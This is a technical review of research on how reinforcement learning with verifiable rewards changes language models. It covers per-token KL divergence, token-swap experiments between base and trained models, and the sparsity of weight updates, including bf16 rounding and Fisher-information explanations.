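*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), another paper from the Qwen Pilot team, found that per-token KL also clusters near zero in three more comparisons of trained and base models, and explained why. For a sampled token with probability π, the gradient on the model's output scores is proportional to 1 − π. With the same advantage, a token at 10% probability gets a gradient 90 times as large as a token at 99%. Most tokens in a solution are nearly certain given the text before them, so their gradients are very small.

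*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) supports this account. It uses the base model alone to predict which positions fall in the 10% with the highest KL between the trained and base models. The probability the base model gave to the token it sampled was a very good predictor. So the changes are mostly where the base model was already unsure, although DAPO also overturned some choices that Qwen2.5-32B had made with confidence.

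For most of the tokens it changes, RLVR chooses among options the base model already favored, but the exceptions may matter a great deal. Under DAPO, at most 17% of positions changed noticeably, and about 5% of the large changes promoted a token with a base probability below 1%. A 4,000-token solution would therefore contain at most about 34 such tokens, which still gives the model many chances to take an unusual step. When the Qwen Pilot team trained a 7B model while excluding the least likely tokens, which together held 5% of the probability at each sampling step, performance fell substantially, and stricter filters reduced it further. Meng and colleagues also report that their stronger models promoted unlikely tokens more often.

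### KL during training

Developers often log an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model during training. The RLHF Book's lecture on regularization shows the curve for OLMo-2-7B, an open base model trained with GRPO and no KL penalty. Over about a million sampled answers, the reward climbs while the KL rises and then fluctuates, so the model stopped moving steadily away from the reference even without a penalty. The lecture calls this a healthy shape and says that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

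In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.4B "looped" model, which passes each token through the same layers four times. They trained it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, starting from a checkpoint that had only been pre-trained. Over 140 steps, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 47.3%. The logged KL averaged 0.013 over the first 20 steps and 0.084 over the last 20.

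In five other runs, the model barely changed. One run trained on harder maths, starting from a checkpoint that already solved 77% of its practice problems. Its KL reached only 0.003, and accuracy didn't improve. The other four used a learning rate ten times lower. Their KL stayed near 0.0002, and they also brought no clear gain. A model has to change at least a little to learn anything, but we can't determine from these runs how much change a given gain requires.

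Marchenko and colleagues don't state whether their logged KL of 0.084 is in nats per token or per response. Raising average accuracy from 35.3% to 47.3% requires a KL of at least 0.03 nats per response, or somewhat more if the gains were uneven across problems. If the logged figure is per response, it is less than three times that minimum. If it is per token, a 200-token solution is about 17 nats from the reference, or over 500 times the minimum. The figure is more likely per token, since GRPO normally computes its KL term at each token. But the sample code in the RLHF Book's lecture adds up the differences over all the tokens in a response, so logged values from two training programs may not be comparable.

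### What a small change means for a whole response

The gap between the trained model and the reference model grows with the length of the solution. At 0.084 nats per token, it reaches 420 nats over a 5,000-token solution. If the starting model was right 10% of the time, becoming right every time needs only 2.3 nats. Nearly all of the 420 nats would then come from changes in which correct solutions the trained model writes and how it words them.

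Changes at a small fraction of token positions can add up to a large difference over a whole response. Suppose training raises one token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 at each of 200 positions in a 4,000-token solution, and leaves the other 95% of positions unchanged. The KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model is then about 102 nats over the whole solution. A typical solution from the trained model is about 10^44 times less likely under the starting model.

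That ratio is less dramatic than it sounds, because any particular long text is very unlikely, even under the model that generated it. At an entropy of 0.3 nats per token, a typical 5,000-token solution has a probability of about e^−1500 under that model. With a KL of 420 nats, its probability under the reference model is about e^−1920. The text's total surprisal is therefore about 28% higher under the reference model, and the two models' predictions for any given word are usually similar.

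Some of the extra divergence may also be unavoidable in practice. To match the filtered model token by token, a network would have to compute at every step how each possible next token affects the chance of reaching a correct answer. Real networks can't do this precisely, but they can learn general strategies such as checking a calculation or trying another method. These strategies also change the text of solutions that would have been correct anyway.

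When researchers say RLVR makes a small change, they usually mean that the base and trained models agree about most next tokens when both read the same text, not that the change is near the theoretical minimum. A KL budget of 10 nats per response, set to limit optimization, would be well above the minimum for most problems, but it would rule out a model that averages 0.01 nats per token over 5,000 tokens, a total of 50 nats. Many developers now set no such budget. According to the RLHF Book's lecture, the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, have no KL penalty towards a reference model.

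### How the result depends on where researchers measure

Averages over a response can hide a large change in its first few words. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) measured the KL divergence between trained and base models in both directions and found that it peaks at the first two tokens, then stays small. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of an opening that leads into "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and the probability of starting with "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. These shifts alone imply a divergence from the base model of at least 0.68 nats for Olmo-3-7B and 1.20 nats for Qwen3-14B. Either would add almost nothing to the per-token average over a 5,000-token response.

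Meng and colleagues likewise found the highest average divergence near the start of responses, with a smaller rise near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* found that a token's position in the response hardly helps to predict where KL is high. The two findings are compatible because two opening tokens are a tiny share of a long response, so they can change more than any others and still have almost no influence on a prediction made across all positions.

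The change can also be large on tasks outside the training. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two base models either on maths or on following instructions about format and wording, with a program checking the answers in both cases. They then measured JS divergence on text written by the base models. On AIME problems, the divergence at the first token was 10 to 107 times the average in the interior of the response.

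Wei and colleagues examined the 10% of positions that changed most and found the same pattern as the Qwen Pilot team: 89% to 99% of the trained models' top choices were already among the base model's top three. The first token of an AIME answer was an exception. After training on instructions, both models most often opened with "Answer", which the base models had given average probabilities of only 1.9% and 0.4% and typically ranked about 15th or 18th. The trained models now tended to state an answer before working it out, and as a result they solved fewer of the problems even with many tries. An average over positions would barely show this change. The researchers ran each training configuration only once, so the exact figures could vary.

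A KL penalty on responses also leaves out the model's predictions about the questions. A language model assigns a probability to every token of a question it reads, even though RLVR trains only on the answer. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) multiplied these probabilities to get the likelihood of each question and tracked how it changed from its value before training. During GRPO training with a KL penalty, this "query KL" rose steadily while the KL on responses stayed nearly flat. The penalty kept the answers close to the reference model, but changes to the shared weights still affected the model's predictions about other text.

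Query drift is harder to interpret than a change in answers, because the model is normally given questions and doesn't generate them. Zhou and colleagues also estimated it on a fixed set of training questions, whereas a true KL divergence would require questions sampled from the model. Still, controlling it may be useful. When they replaced the usual penalty with one on query drift and gave more weight to questions that were typical for the original model, average accuracy over six maths benchmarks rose from 27.4% to 33.6%. They made both changes together, so the drift penalty may account for only part of the gain.

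## Experiments that swap tokens between the trained and the base model

RLVR noticeably changes a model's predictions at only a small share of positions. To test whether those changes cause the gain in accuracy, researchers give both models the same unfinished response, add the next token from one of them, and repeat with the updated text. In the forward version, the base model generates the response, except that the trained model supplies the next token where the two models' predictions differ. In the reverse version, the trained model generates the response, and the base model supplies the tokens where their predictions differ.

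Forward swaps insert the trained model's tokens at certain positions while the base model generates the rest. If this raises accuracy to the trained model's level, those tokens are enough to produce the gain. Reverse swaps insert the base model's tokens into the trained model's output. If this removes the gain, the trained model depends on its own token choices at those positions.

### Cross-sampling

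In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot team ran both versions, which it calls cross-sampling, on Qwen2.5-32B and two models trained from it, one with SimpleRL and one with DAPO. The team swapped a token when the JS divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions exceeded a threshold, set between 0.03 and 0.1 for these models. A rise in one token's probability from 10% to about 29% is enough to reach 0.03.

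The team also capped the number of swaps and let the default model finish the response alone once the cap was reached. The table lists the number of swaps needed to roughly match the other model's accuracy.

| Test and trained model | Direction | Swaps per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8% → over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 26% → about 8% |
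| AIME 2024, DAPO | forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8% → over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 45% → about 8% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5% → over 14% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | forward | 230 | 6.5% | 5% → over 33% |

These counts leave out positions where the second model picked the same token the first would have written. Including those positions makes the shares 1.4 to 2 times as large.

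Accuracy rose steadily as the cap increased, and even the first few swaps helped. It rose much more slowly when the swaps were at random positions. DAPO, which improved the model more than SimpleRL did, also needed about seven times as many swaps on AIME 2024. The reverse results are harder to interpret because a single bad step can ruin a solution, although the base model's substitutes were mostly reasonable-looking tokens.

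### RL-Replace

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* uses a simpler rule, RL-Replace, which has no threshold. At each step, the program compares the two models' most probable tokens. If they match, the base model samples the next token as usual; otherwise, the program uses the trained model's most probable token. The researchers tested this on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. Each method attempted every problem 16 times.

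| Method | pass@1 (accuracy on a single try) | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| As above, with the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| RL-Replace | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

RL-Replace recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 (95% interval 77% to 109%) while taking about 4% of its tokens, roughly 250 per response, from the trained model. On MATH-500, an easier set of competition problems, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family. The control in the third row of the table shows that taking the most probable token instead of sampling brings only a small part of the benefit, and that the rest depends on using the trained model's choice.

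One of the problems asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The base model got it wrong all 16 times. One RL-Replace response had a count of 51 pairs in one family of solutions and 67 in another, for a total of 118. The base model's top choice for the next token would have started a new heading, but the trained model's was "Wait". The response then continued with a check for overlap between the families, which showed that both contained (0, 0) and led to the correct answer of 117. The base model wrote most of that check, and "Wait" was one of 84 tokens that the trained model supplied out of the response's 2,085.

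A similar swap failed on a geometry problem. The base model then questioned an incorrect assumption, but kept it and got the wrong answer.

Most swaps look much less important than "Wait". In 38 correct RL-Replace responses to problems that the base model had missed all 16 times, about 75% of the swaps that changed the text were ordinary wording changes, and only 2% were opening or pause words. The experiment doesn't show how many of the wording changes mattered.

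RL-Replace also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 tries per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, versus 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model has a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, while the interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. The ordering was the same for a larger pair of models based on Qwen3-8B. Choosing one model to write each whole response, with the trained model writing 92% of them, gave the same single-try accuracy as RL-Replace but solved only 61.5% of the problems in 256 tries.

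RLVR therefore seems to make at least two separable changes. It improves the model's choices at certain points, and it narrows the range of its responses. Among 16 responses to a problem, the trained model had 3.2 different openings on average, the base model 15.6 and RL-Replace 9.7. Using RL-Replace to get better choices with less narrowing takes extra compute, however, because it runs both models at every step.

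### How much of the recovery is built into the design

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, argue from a swap experiment that RLVR selects among options the base model already has and doesn't teach it new abilities. They compared four pairs of base and trained models on MATH-500, using greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most probable token. The trained model preferred a different token at 1% to 4% of positions. That token was nearly always among the base model's top five, and fell outside them at no more than 0.12% of positions. In what they call an oracle intervention, the researchers replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. The base model's accuracy then matched the trained model's exactly in all four pairs.

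With greedy decoding, the experiment's design almost guarantees that match. The base model writes the response, and the program inserts the trained model's token wherever the two disagree. Every token is therefore the trained model's first choice, except possibly at the rare positions where that choice fell outside the base model's top five. Any two models with the same vocabulary would give this result, however different they were. The informative result is how few corrections were needed.

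Akgül and colleagues also tried inserting random tokens from the base model's top 20, but this did no better than the base model alone. The control is weak because a token ranked 15th or 20th will often make a solution go wrong.

Cross-sampling has a milder form of the same problem. Each token comes either from the trained model or from the base model at a position where the two nearly agree, so the mixture has to resemble the trained model. An appendix to *Sparse but Critical* proves this for a rule that swaps whenever the KL divergence at a token exceeds ε:

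$$D(\text{mixed}\,\|\,\text{trained}) \le \varepsilon \times \text{average number of tokens the base model writes}$$

The divergence here is measured over a whole response. SimpleRL raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, and two models with those accuracies can be as little as 0.1 nats apart, so the bound guarantees similar accuracy only when ε is tiny. If the base model writes 1,000 tokens, an ε of 0.000001 limits the divergence to 0.001 nats, which keeps the two accuracies within about 2 points of each other. An ε of 0.03 raises the limit to 30 nats, which guarantees practically nothing about accuracy. The bound therefore didn't guarantee the recovery at the thresholds the team used. The recovery shows that the many small differences below the threshold matter little for accuracy, although they could have added up over a long response. RL-Replace supports a similar conclusion, because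 the base model still samples from its own probabilities wherever the two models have the same top token.

Even so, needing few swaps doesn't show that they are easy to choose. In all of these designs, the trained model processes the whole response so far at every step, helps determine where to intervene, and supplies the token. A chess grandmaster who took over for two moves in a beginner's game might turn a loss into a win, but that wouldn't show that the beginner was nearly as good. There are also very many combinations to choose from, about 10^119 with three plausible tokens at each of 250 positions, though many of them would presumably work.

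Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) in effect tested this objection in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*. They let Qwen3-8B, a full reasoning model, supply tokens to Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a model less than a tenth of its size. The larger model is not a lightly trained version of the smaller one, yet when it supplied about 4% of the tokens, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 13.0% to 29.1%. When it supplied about 13%, accuracy reached 52.4%, higher than the 43.4% achieved by the reasoning version of the 0.6B model.

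Swapping a small share of tokens can raise accuracy substantially even when the two models differ greatly. The choice of positions also mattered, since accuracy reached only 26.4% when the 8B model supplied 25% of the tokens at random positions.

The two experiments still suggest that RLVR leaves a model much closer to its base than an unrelated strong model would be. The 8B model alone scored 78.1%, so swapping 4% of tokens closed about a quarter of the gap to it, and swapping 13% closed about three fifths. In the AIME experiment, swapping 4% of tokens closed nine tenths of the gap between a base model and the model trained from it. The comparison is rough because the problems and swap rules differ.

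Swaps also change much more of a response than the tokens they replace. RL-Replace responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens in the RL-Replace responses, but it was continuing text that it would rarely have produced by itself, so that percentage greatly understates how much the responses changed as a whole.

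The number of swaps is also a crude measure of distance at each position. RL-Replace makes a swap when training lowers the top token's probability from 51% to 49% and another token becomes the most likely, but not when training raises that probability from 51% to 99%.

### Opening words

Better evidence that the base model already has an ability comes from interventions that don't use the trained model while the response is being written. The simplest intervention fixes the first word. All 1,920 RL-Replace responses on AIME began with "Alright", so the researchers forced the base model to start with "Alright" and let it write the rest on its own. This recovered 35% of the gain from training. Later swaps added another 5.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6), more than half the gain.

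The 35% figure is imprecise. The base model's accuracy varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and forcing the slightly longer opening "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. Some of the benefit may also have little to do with reasoning. In 43% of the RL-Replace responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests the base model was continuing the chat format instead of starting on the problem.

Wang and colleagues, who found that training changes the first two tokens most, got much larger effects from fixing them:

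| Model | Fixed opening | MATH-500, base model | MATH-500, base model with opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay" | 42% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | "Alright," | 72% | 87% |

The version of Olmo-3-7B trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%, slightly less than the base model with its fixed opening. The researchers found these openings without using a trained model or any correct answers. They listed 20 openings that were already likely under the base model, sampled 16 solutions to each of 30 problems with each opening, and kept the opening whose final answers agreed most often. Longer responses alone don't explain the gain, because some other openings made Olmo's responses about twice as long as the "Okay" responses, yet scored below the base model with no fixed opening.

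"Okay" works because it opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the last phase of Olmo's pre-training. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. The base model had learned to write long, careful solutions from these examples, and the opening word triggers that behaviour.

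RLVR may need to change a base model only slightly if the model was already trained on many reasoning examples, and much more if it wasn't. This complicates any claim about how little RLVR changes a model. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

It isn't clear why the opening accounts for nearly the whole gain in their experiments but only about a third of it on AIME. The difficulty of AIME can't fully explain the difference, because the opening also brought Qwen3-14B up to its trained version's level on AIME 2024. But they had trained that version on MATH, which has easier problems, so it may have learned less beyond how to begin.

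### Power sampling and fixed rules

Alternatively, RLVR may just make a model's likely responses likelier. If so, sampling differently from the base model could give the same benefit. Karan and Du (2025) proposed power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole response to some power and rescales. With a power of 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. A computer can't do this exactly for long texts, so the method approximates it by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response and accepting or rejecting each change.

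In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500 for three model pairs. On the 120 AIME problems, it brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 10.9%, which is above ordinary sampling in the same test (9.9%) but below greedy decoding (11.7%), so it recovered none of the gain beyond what greedy decoding gave. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 7% to 13%.

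A plausible reason is that a likely response isn't necessarily correct. Once a text starts repeating itself, each further repetition is very probable, so power sampling favours it, whereas RLVR favours responses that pass the check. However, the experiment used only one power and capped responses at 8,192 tokens, and the rewriting procedure may have stopped well short of its target distribution. The result is therefore stronger evidence against power sampling as a practical substitute for training than against every version of the idea that RLVR sharpens what the base model already does.

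Simple rules for imitating the trained model did worse. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Forcing "Wait" wherever the base model began a new heading straight after a formula reduced accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model must be using information about the solution so far, which the rule lacks, to decide when a pause is worthwhile.

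Finding where to intervene seems easier than choosing the right token. Akgül and colleagues inserted the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy was high, without checking whether the two models disagreed. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one of their four model pairs and came close in another. The base model's entropy can therefore indicate roughly where to intervene, although the experiment still relied on the trained model to choose the tokens.

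### Replacing the reinforcement learning loop

To test how few parameters are needed to reproduce the trained model's choices, Akgül and colleagues froze the base model and added a low-rank adapter, a set of small trainable matrices attached to its attention layers. They trained the adapter to copy the trained model's next-token probabilities on that model's solutions to 100 problems. Adapters with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model matched the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K. For the 1.5B model, an adapter with 0.04% as many parameters as the base reached 48.2% on MATH-500, compared with 49.2% for the trained model.

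This shows that a small change to the weights can store the improvement, at least as measured by accuracy on these benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about how hard the improvement is to find, because the adapter learned from the trained model's probabilities for up to 64 candidate tokens at every position, whereas RLVR gets a single right-or-wrong signal for a whole response.

The researchers then built ReasonMaxxer, a method that doesn't need a trained model. It starts with 150 maths problems and samples 20 solutions to each from the base model. It keeps 50 problems that the model solves only some of the time, which gives 1,000 solutions. In these solutions, it marks the few per cent of tokens where the base model was most uncertain. An adapter then learns to make the marked tokens more likely if they came from a correct solution and less likely if they came from a wrong one. On all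 other tokens, a penalty on D(starting‖trained) keeps the model close to its base. Training takes one pass through the data.

Average accuracy over six maths benchmarks was close to that of two published reinforcement learning recipes, SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero:

| Starting model | Base | SimpleRL-Zoo | Open-Reasoner-Zero | ReasonMaxxer | Cost of ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
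| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7% | 24.6% | 28.2% | $4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 41.0% | 48.5% | 47.2% | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 40.9% | 43.6% | 44.0% | $25 |

The reinforcement learning runs in the table cost between $200 and about $103,000, partly by the researchers' own estimates.

ReasonMaxxer keeps much of reinforcement learning, although Akgül and colleagues describe it as free of reinforcement learning. It weights each solution by the same advantage that GRPO computes, and at the first update the gradient on the marked tokens is an ordinary policy gradient. The method removes the loop in which the model improves, writes new solutions and learns from those, so it's closer to a single round of reinforcement learning on the tokens that matter most. It also needs the incorrect solutions. On MATH-500, the full method raised the 1.5B model's score from 29.8% to 50.2%, while training on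 correct solutions alone raised it only to 39.8%.

The comparison also uses fairly weak reinforcement learning. In these tests, the SimpleRL-Zoo version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 6.7% on AIME 2024 and ReasonMaxxer scored 11.7%. The Qwen Pilot team measured 25.5% for its SimpleRL model and 44.8% for the DAPO model, both trained from the same base. Differences in prompts and sampling probably explain part of the gap between the two sets of results, since the base model's scores also differed, at 1.7% and 8.2% respectively. Still, nobody has shown that ReasonMaxxer can match a run as strong as DAPO's.

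ReasonMaxxer may not match a full RLVR run on problems the base model never solved, because it discards those problems and takes all its solutions from the base model. In a full RLVR run, training on easier problems can bring some of them within reach.

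## Measured changes in weights and internal features

RLVR changes a model's weights very little. In many runs, most of the saved weights stay exactly the same, though much of this is due to rounding. The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. Most studies find that RLVR strengthens internal features the model already had, although training on very hard problems seems to strengthen many more features.

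### Update sparsity

Update sparsity is the share of a model's stored weights that are the same before and after training. For a model with n weights, it is

$$\text{sparsity} = 1-\frac{\text{number of weights that changed}}{n}$$

If training changes 2 billion of a model's 10 billion weights, the update sparsity is 80%. The trained model still uses all 10 billion.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights hadn't changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its base model's weights after more than 8,000 training steps. The changed weights were spread across nearly every weight matrix at similar densities.

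The top of that range comes from offline methods such as DPO and KTO, not RLVR. Mukherjee and colleagues count these methods as reinforcement learning, but they train on a fixed set of better and worse answers instead of sampling new ones from the model as it learns. The four on-policy models range from 68.5% to 86%.

The figures also depend on how large a difference counts as a change. The main results ignore differences of up to 0.00001, but an appendix repeats the measurement with a much stricter threshold:

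| Model and method | On-policy | Unchanged, ignoring differences up to 0.00001 | Unchanged, ignoring differences up to 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | yes | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B, PRIME | yes | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | yes | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | no | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | no | 96.0% | 71.8% |

How many weights change seems to depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. A KL penalty made almost no difference, as a GRPO variant left 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. But SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7%. Training on text close to the model's own also produced a smaller KL divergence in outputs.

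Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the weights that training left unchanged mattered. They recorded which weights a PRIME run had changed, returned to the starting model and repeated the run with all the other weights frozen. The new model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the original run. About 90% of its weights matched the original run's to within 0.00001, and all matched to within 0.0001.

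This test relies on hindsight, because a full run has to finish before anyone knows which weights to train. The 0.0001 threshold is also loose. At this run's learning rate, one update typically moves a weight by at most about 0.0000005, so a weight needs about 200 updates in the same direction to move 0.0001. Many of the starting model's weights might meet the same threshold.

The updates also had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Mukherjee and colleagues take this result to mean that RLVR's changes don't fit in a low-rank adapter. But scattered changes to a fifth of a large matrix's entries nearly always have full rank, and rank counts a tiny change in some direction the same as a large one. High rank is therefore compatible with Akgül and colleagues' finding that a very small low-rank adapter can reproduce a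 trained model's accuracy.

### How rounding hides small updates

Developers usually store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If an update adds 0.000001 to a weight of 0.02, the result rounds back to the old value. If a program kept only the bf16 copy, the weight would stay the same no matter how many such updates it received.

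Many training programs avoid this by keeping a more precise float32 copy, in which small updates can accumulate. The saved bf16 value changes once the total movement passes half the gap, or 0.00006, which takes about 61 updates of 0.000001 in the same direction. Updates in random directions mostly cancel out, so 1,280 of them typically add up to only √1,280 × 0.000001, or 0.000036. The saved file therefore tends to show changes only in weights that training moved consistently in one direction.

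Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32 and got models with the same performance but no update sparsity. So the improvement doesn't depend on most weights staying unchanged. Measured update sparsity can range from very high to zero depending on the number format.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same explanation in *The Path Not Taken* by raising the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. In the example above, updates ten times as large would move the weight 0.00036 from its starting value, or about three gaps, even if their directions were random.

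Zhu and colleagues found a flaw in the earlier measurement, which counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than a fixed threshold. Smaller weights have smaller gaps between adjacent bf16 values, so no fixed threshold suits every weight. With a threshold of 0.00001, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, even though it has moved by more than 100 representable values. They instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training. On newer models, they found that RLVR left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 19%.

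Five of their RLVR models had the same starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

| Trained model | Training data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | maths | 53.8% |
| Archer-Code | code | 52.5% |
| DeepCoder | code | 45.5% |
| ProRL | mixed | 38.4% |
| ProRL v2 | mixed | 36.3% |

The two ProRL models, from NVIDIA's long training recipe, have the least sparse weight changes of all the RLVR models. The first was trained for more than 3,000 steps. The starting model was produced by SFT, which left only 2.8% of the original weights unchanged, so all five models differ from their base in almost every weight.

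More training probably reduces sparsity, because weights have more time to cross the rounding threshold, but the five runs also differ in data and algorithm. DeepSeek-R1-Zero doesn't fit the trend, with 86% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. Its size may be one reason, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that larger models in the same family tended to be sparser. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, so many of its weights may get fewer useful updates. The sparsest model Zhu and colleagues measured, at 92%, is also a mixture-of-experts model.

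Sparsity still gives some information about how far the weights moved. If a training program keeps a float32 copy of the weights and a stored weight hasn't changed, that weight moved by less than about 0.4% of its value in total. High sparsity therefore shows that most weights moved very little, though they may still have changed slightly.

### Where the updates land

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because different runs update weights in similar places. They propose that three "gates" determine which weights visibly change.

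The first gate is KL divergence. An on-policy update changes the model's outputs only slightly, even without a KL penalty. For a small change Δ in the weights, the resulting divergence is roughly

$$D \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top} F\,\Delta$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Suppose an update may cost at most 0.0001 nats. In a direction where F is 100, the weights can move by only 0.0014. In a direction where F is 0.01, they can move by 0.14. The limit thus leaves much more room for changes that hardly affect the outputs. It applies to each update separately, however, and small updates can add up to a large divergence over a run.

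The second gate is the structure of the pre-trained weights. A weight matrix stretches some inputs much more than others, and the most stretched ones lie along its principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that outputs are especially sensitive to changes in these directions, so updates with a small KL divergence should mostly avoid them. A theorem from linear algebra also limits how far a small update can rotate them. The sine of the rotation angle is at most the size of the update divided by the gap between the stretch factors inside and outside the principal group. With a gap of 1, an update of size 0.05 can rotate them by at most about 3 degrees.

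The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest movements.

Measurements showed that RLVR barely changed the principal directions and stretch factors, while SFT changed both much more. RLVR also changed the smallest weights more often than chance would predict, and the "principal weights" less often. Principal weights are the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix built from its principal directions. The same patterns appeared in models trained to search the web or use other tools.

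Some of this evidence can't distinguish the effect of the second gate from that of the third. Principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight needs a bigger update before its stored value changes. An update of 0.00001 is enough to change a weight of 0.001 but not one of 0.02, so RLVR would seem to avoid large weights even if it applied the same update to every weight. The principal directions could likewise be stable because RLVR's updates are small overall. One of the comparisons matched the RLVR and SFT models on maths accuracy, but their updates may still have differed in size.

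Zhu and colleagues provide more convincing evidence by training the same 1.5B model with different sets of weights frozen and tracking its KL divergence from the starting model. When they trained only the most principal half of the weights, the KL rose slowly and training went worst. When they trained only the non-principal and smallest weights, about 70% of the total, the model closely followed ordinary training and reached similar accuracy.

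The five runs in the table above also changed many of the same weights. In one layer, of the weights changed by at least one run in a pair, an average of 55% to 60% were changed by both, depending on the matrix. Chance would give 37% to 47%. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar overlap between two DPO runs that differed only in random seed. Of the weights changed in one run, 60% also changed in the other, compared with 37% by chance. Rounding must account for part of the overlap, since runs from the same starting model share the same small, easily changed weights, but it wouldn't obviously produce stripes.

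To test whether the pre-trained structure causes the pattern, Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered the internal parts of two layers without changing the network's outputs. After retraining, the overlap in the positions of changed weights fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. This rules out explanations that depend only on a weight's position in the file. It doesn't show that the principal directions in particular are the cause, because reordering a layer moves its weights to new positions, so the overlap would fall even if training changed exactly the same weights as before.

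### The Fisher account

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on principal directions. For each weight i, they define F_i as the average squared sensitivity of the log-probability of the model's own responses to that weight. They then prove a limit on the weight's average gradient g_i, the push it gets from training. For on-policy reinforcement learning, it is

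$$|g_i| \le \sigma\sqrt{F_i}$$

where σ measures how much the reward varies between responses to the same prompt. With a reward of 0 or 1 and an accuracy of p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is never more than 0.5. If F_i is 0.0001, the weight's gradient can't exceed 0.005, whatever behaviour the reward favours.

The same formula holds for SFT, but σ measures the mismatch between the supplied answers and the model's own. If the model would write the supplied solution once in a million tries, σ is about 1,000. SFT can therefore make large changes to weights that RLVR barely changes. If the supplied answers resemble the model's own, σ is small, which fits the finding that SFT on a model's own answers also produces sparse updates.

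Most weights have a low F_i partly because changing a weight tends to shift the scores of the likely next tokens by similar amounts. After "She drank a cup of", changing a weight might raise the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally, which leaves their relative probabilities the same. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average sensitivity at each token was 16% of what it would be if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. After 1,000 steps of training, it was 4%.

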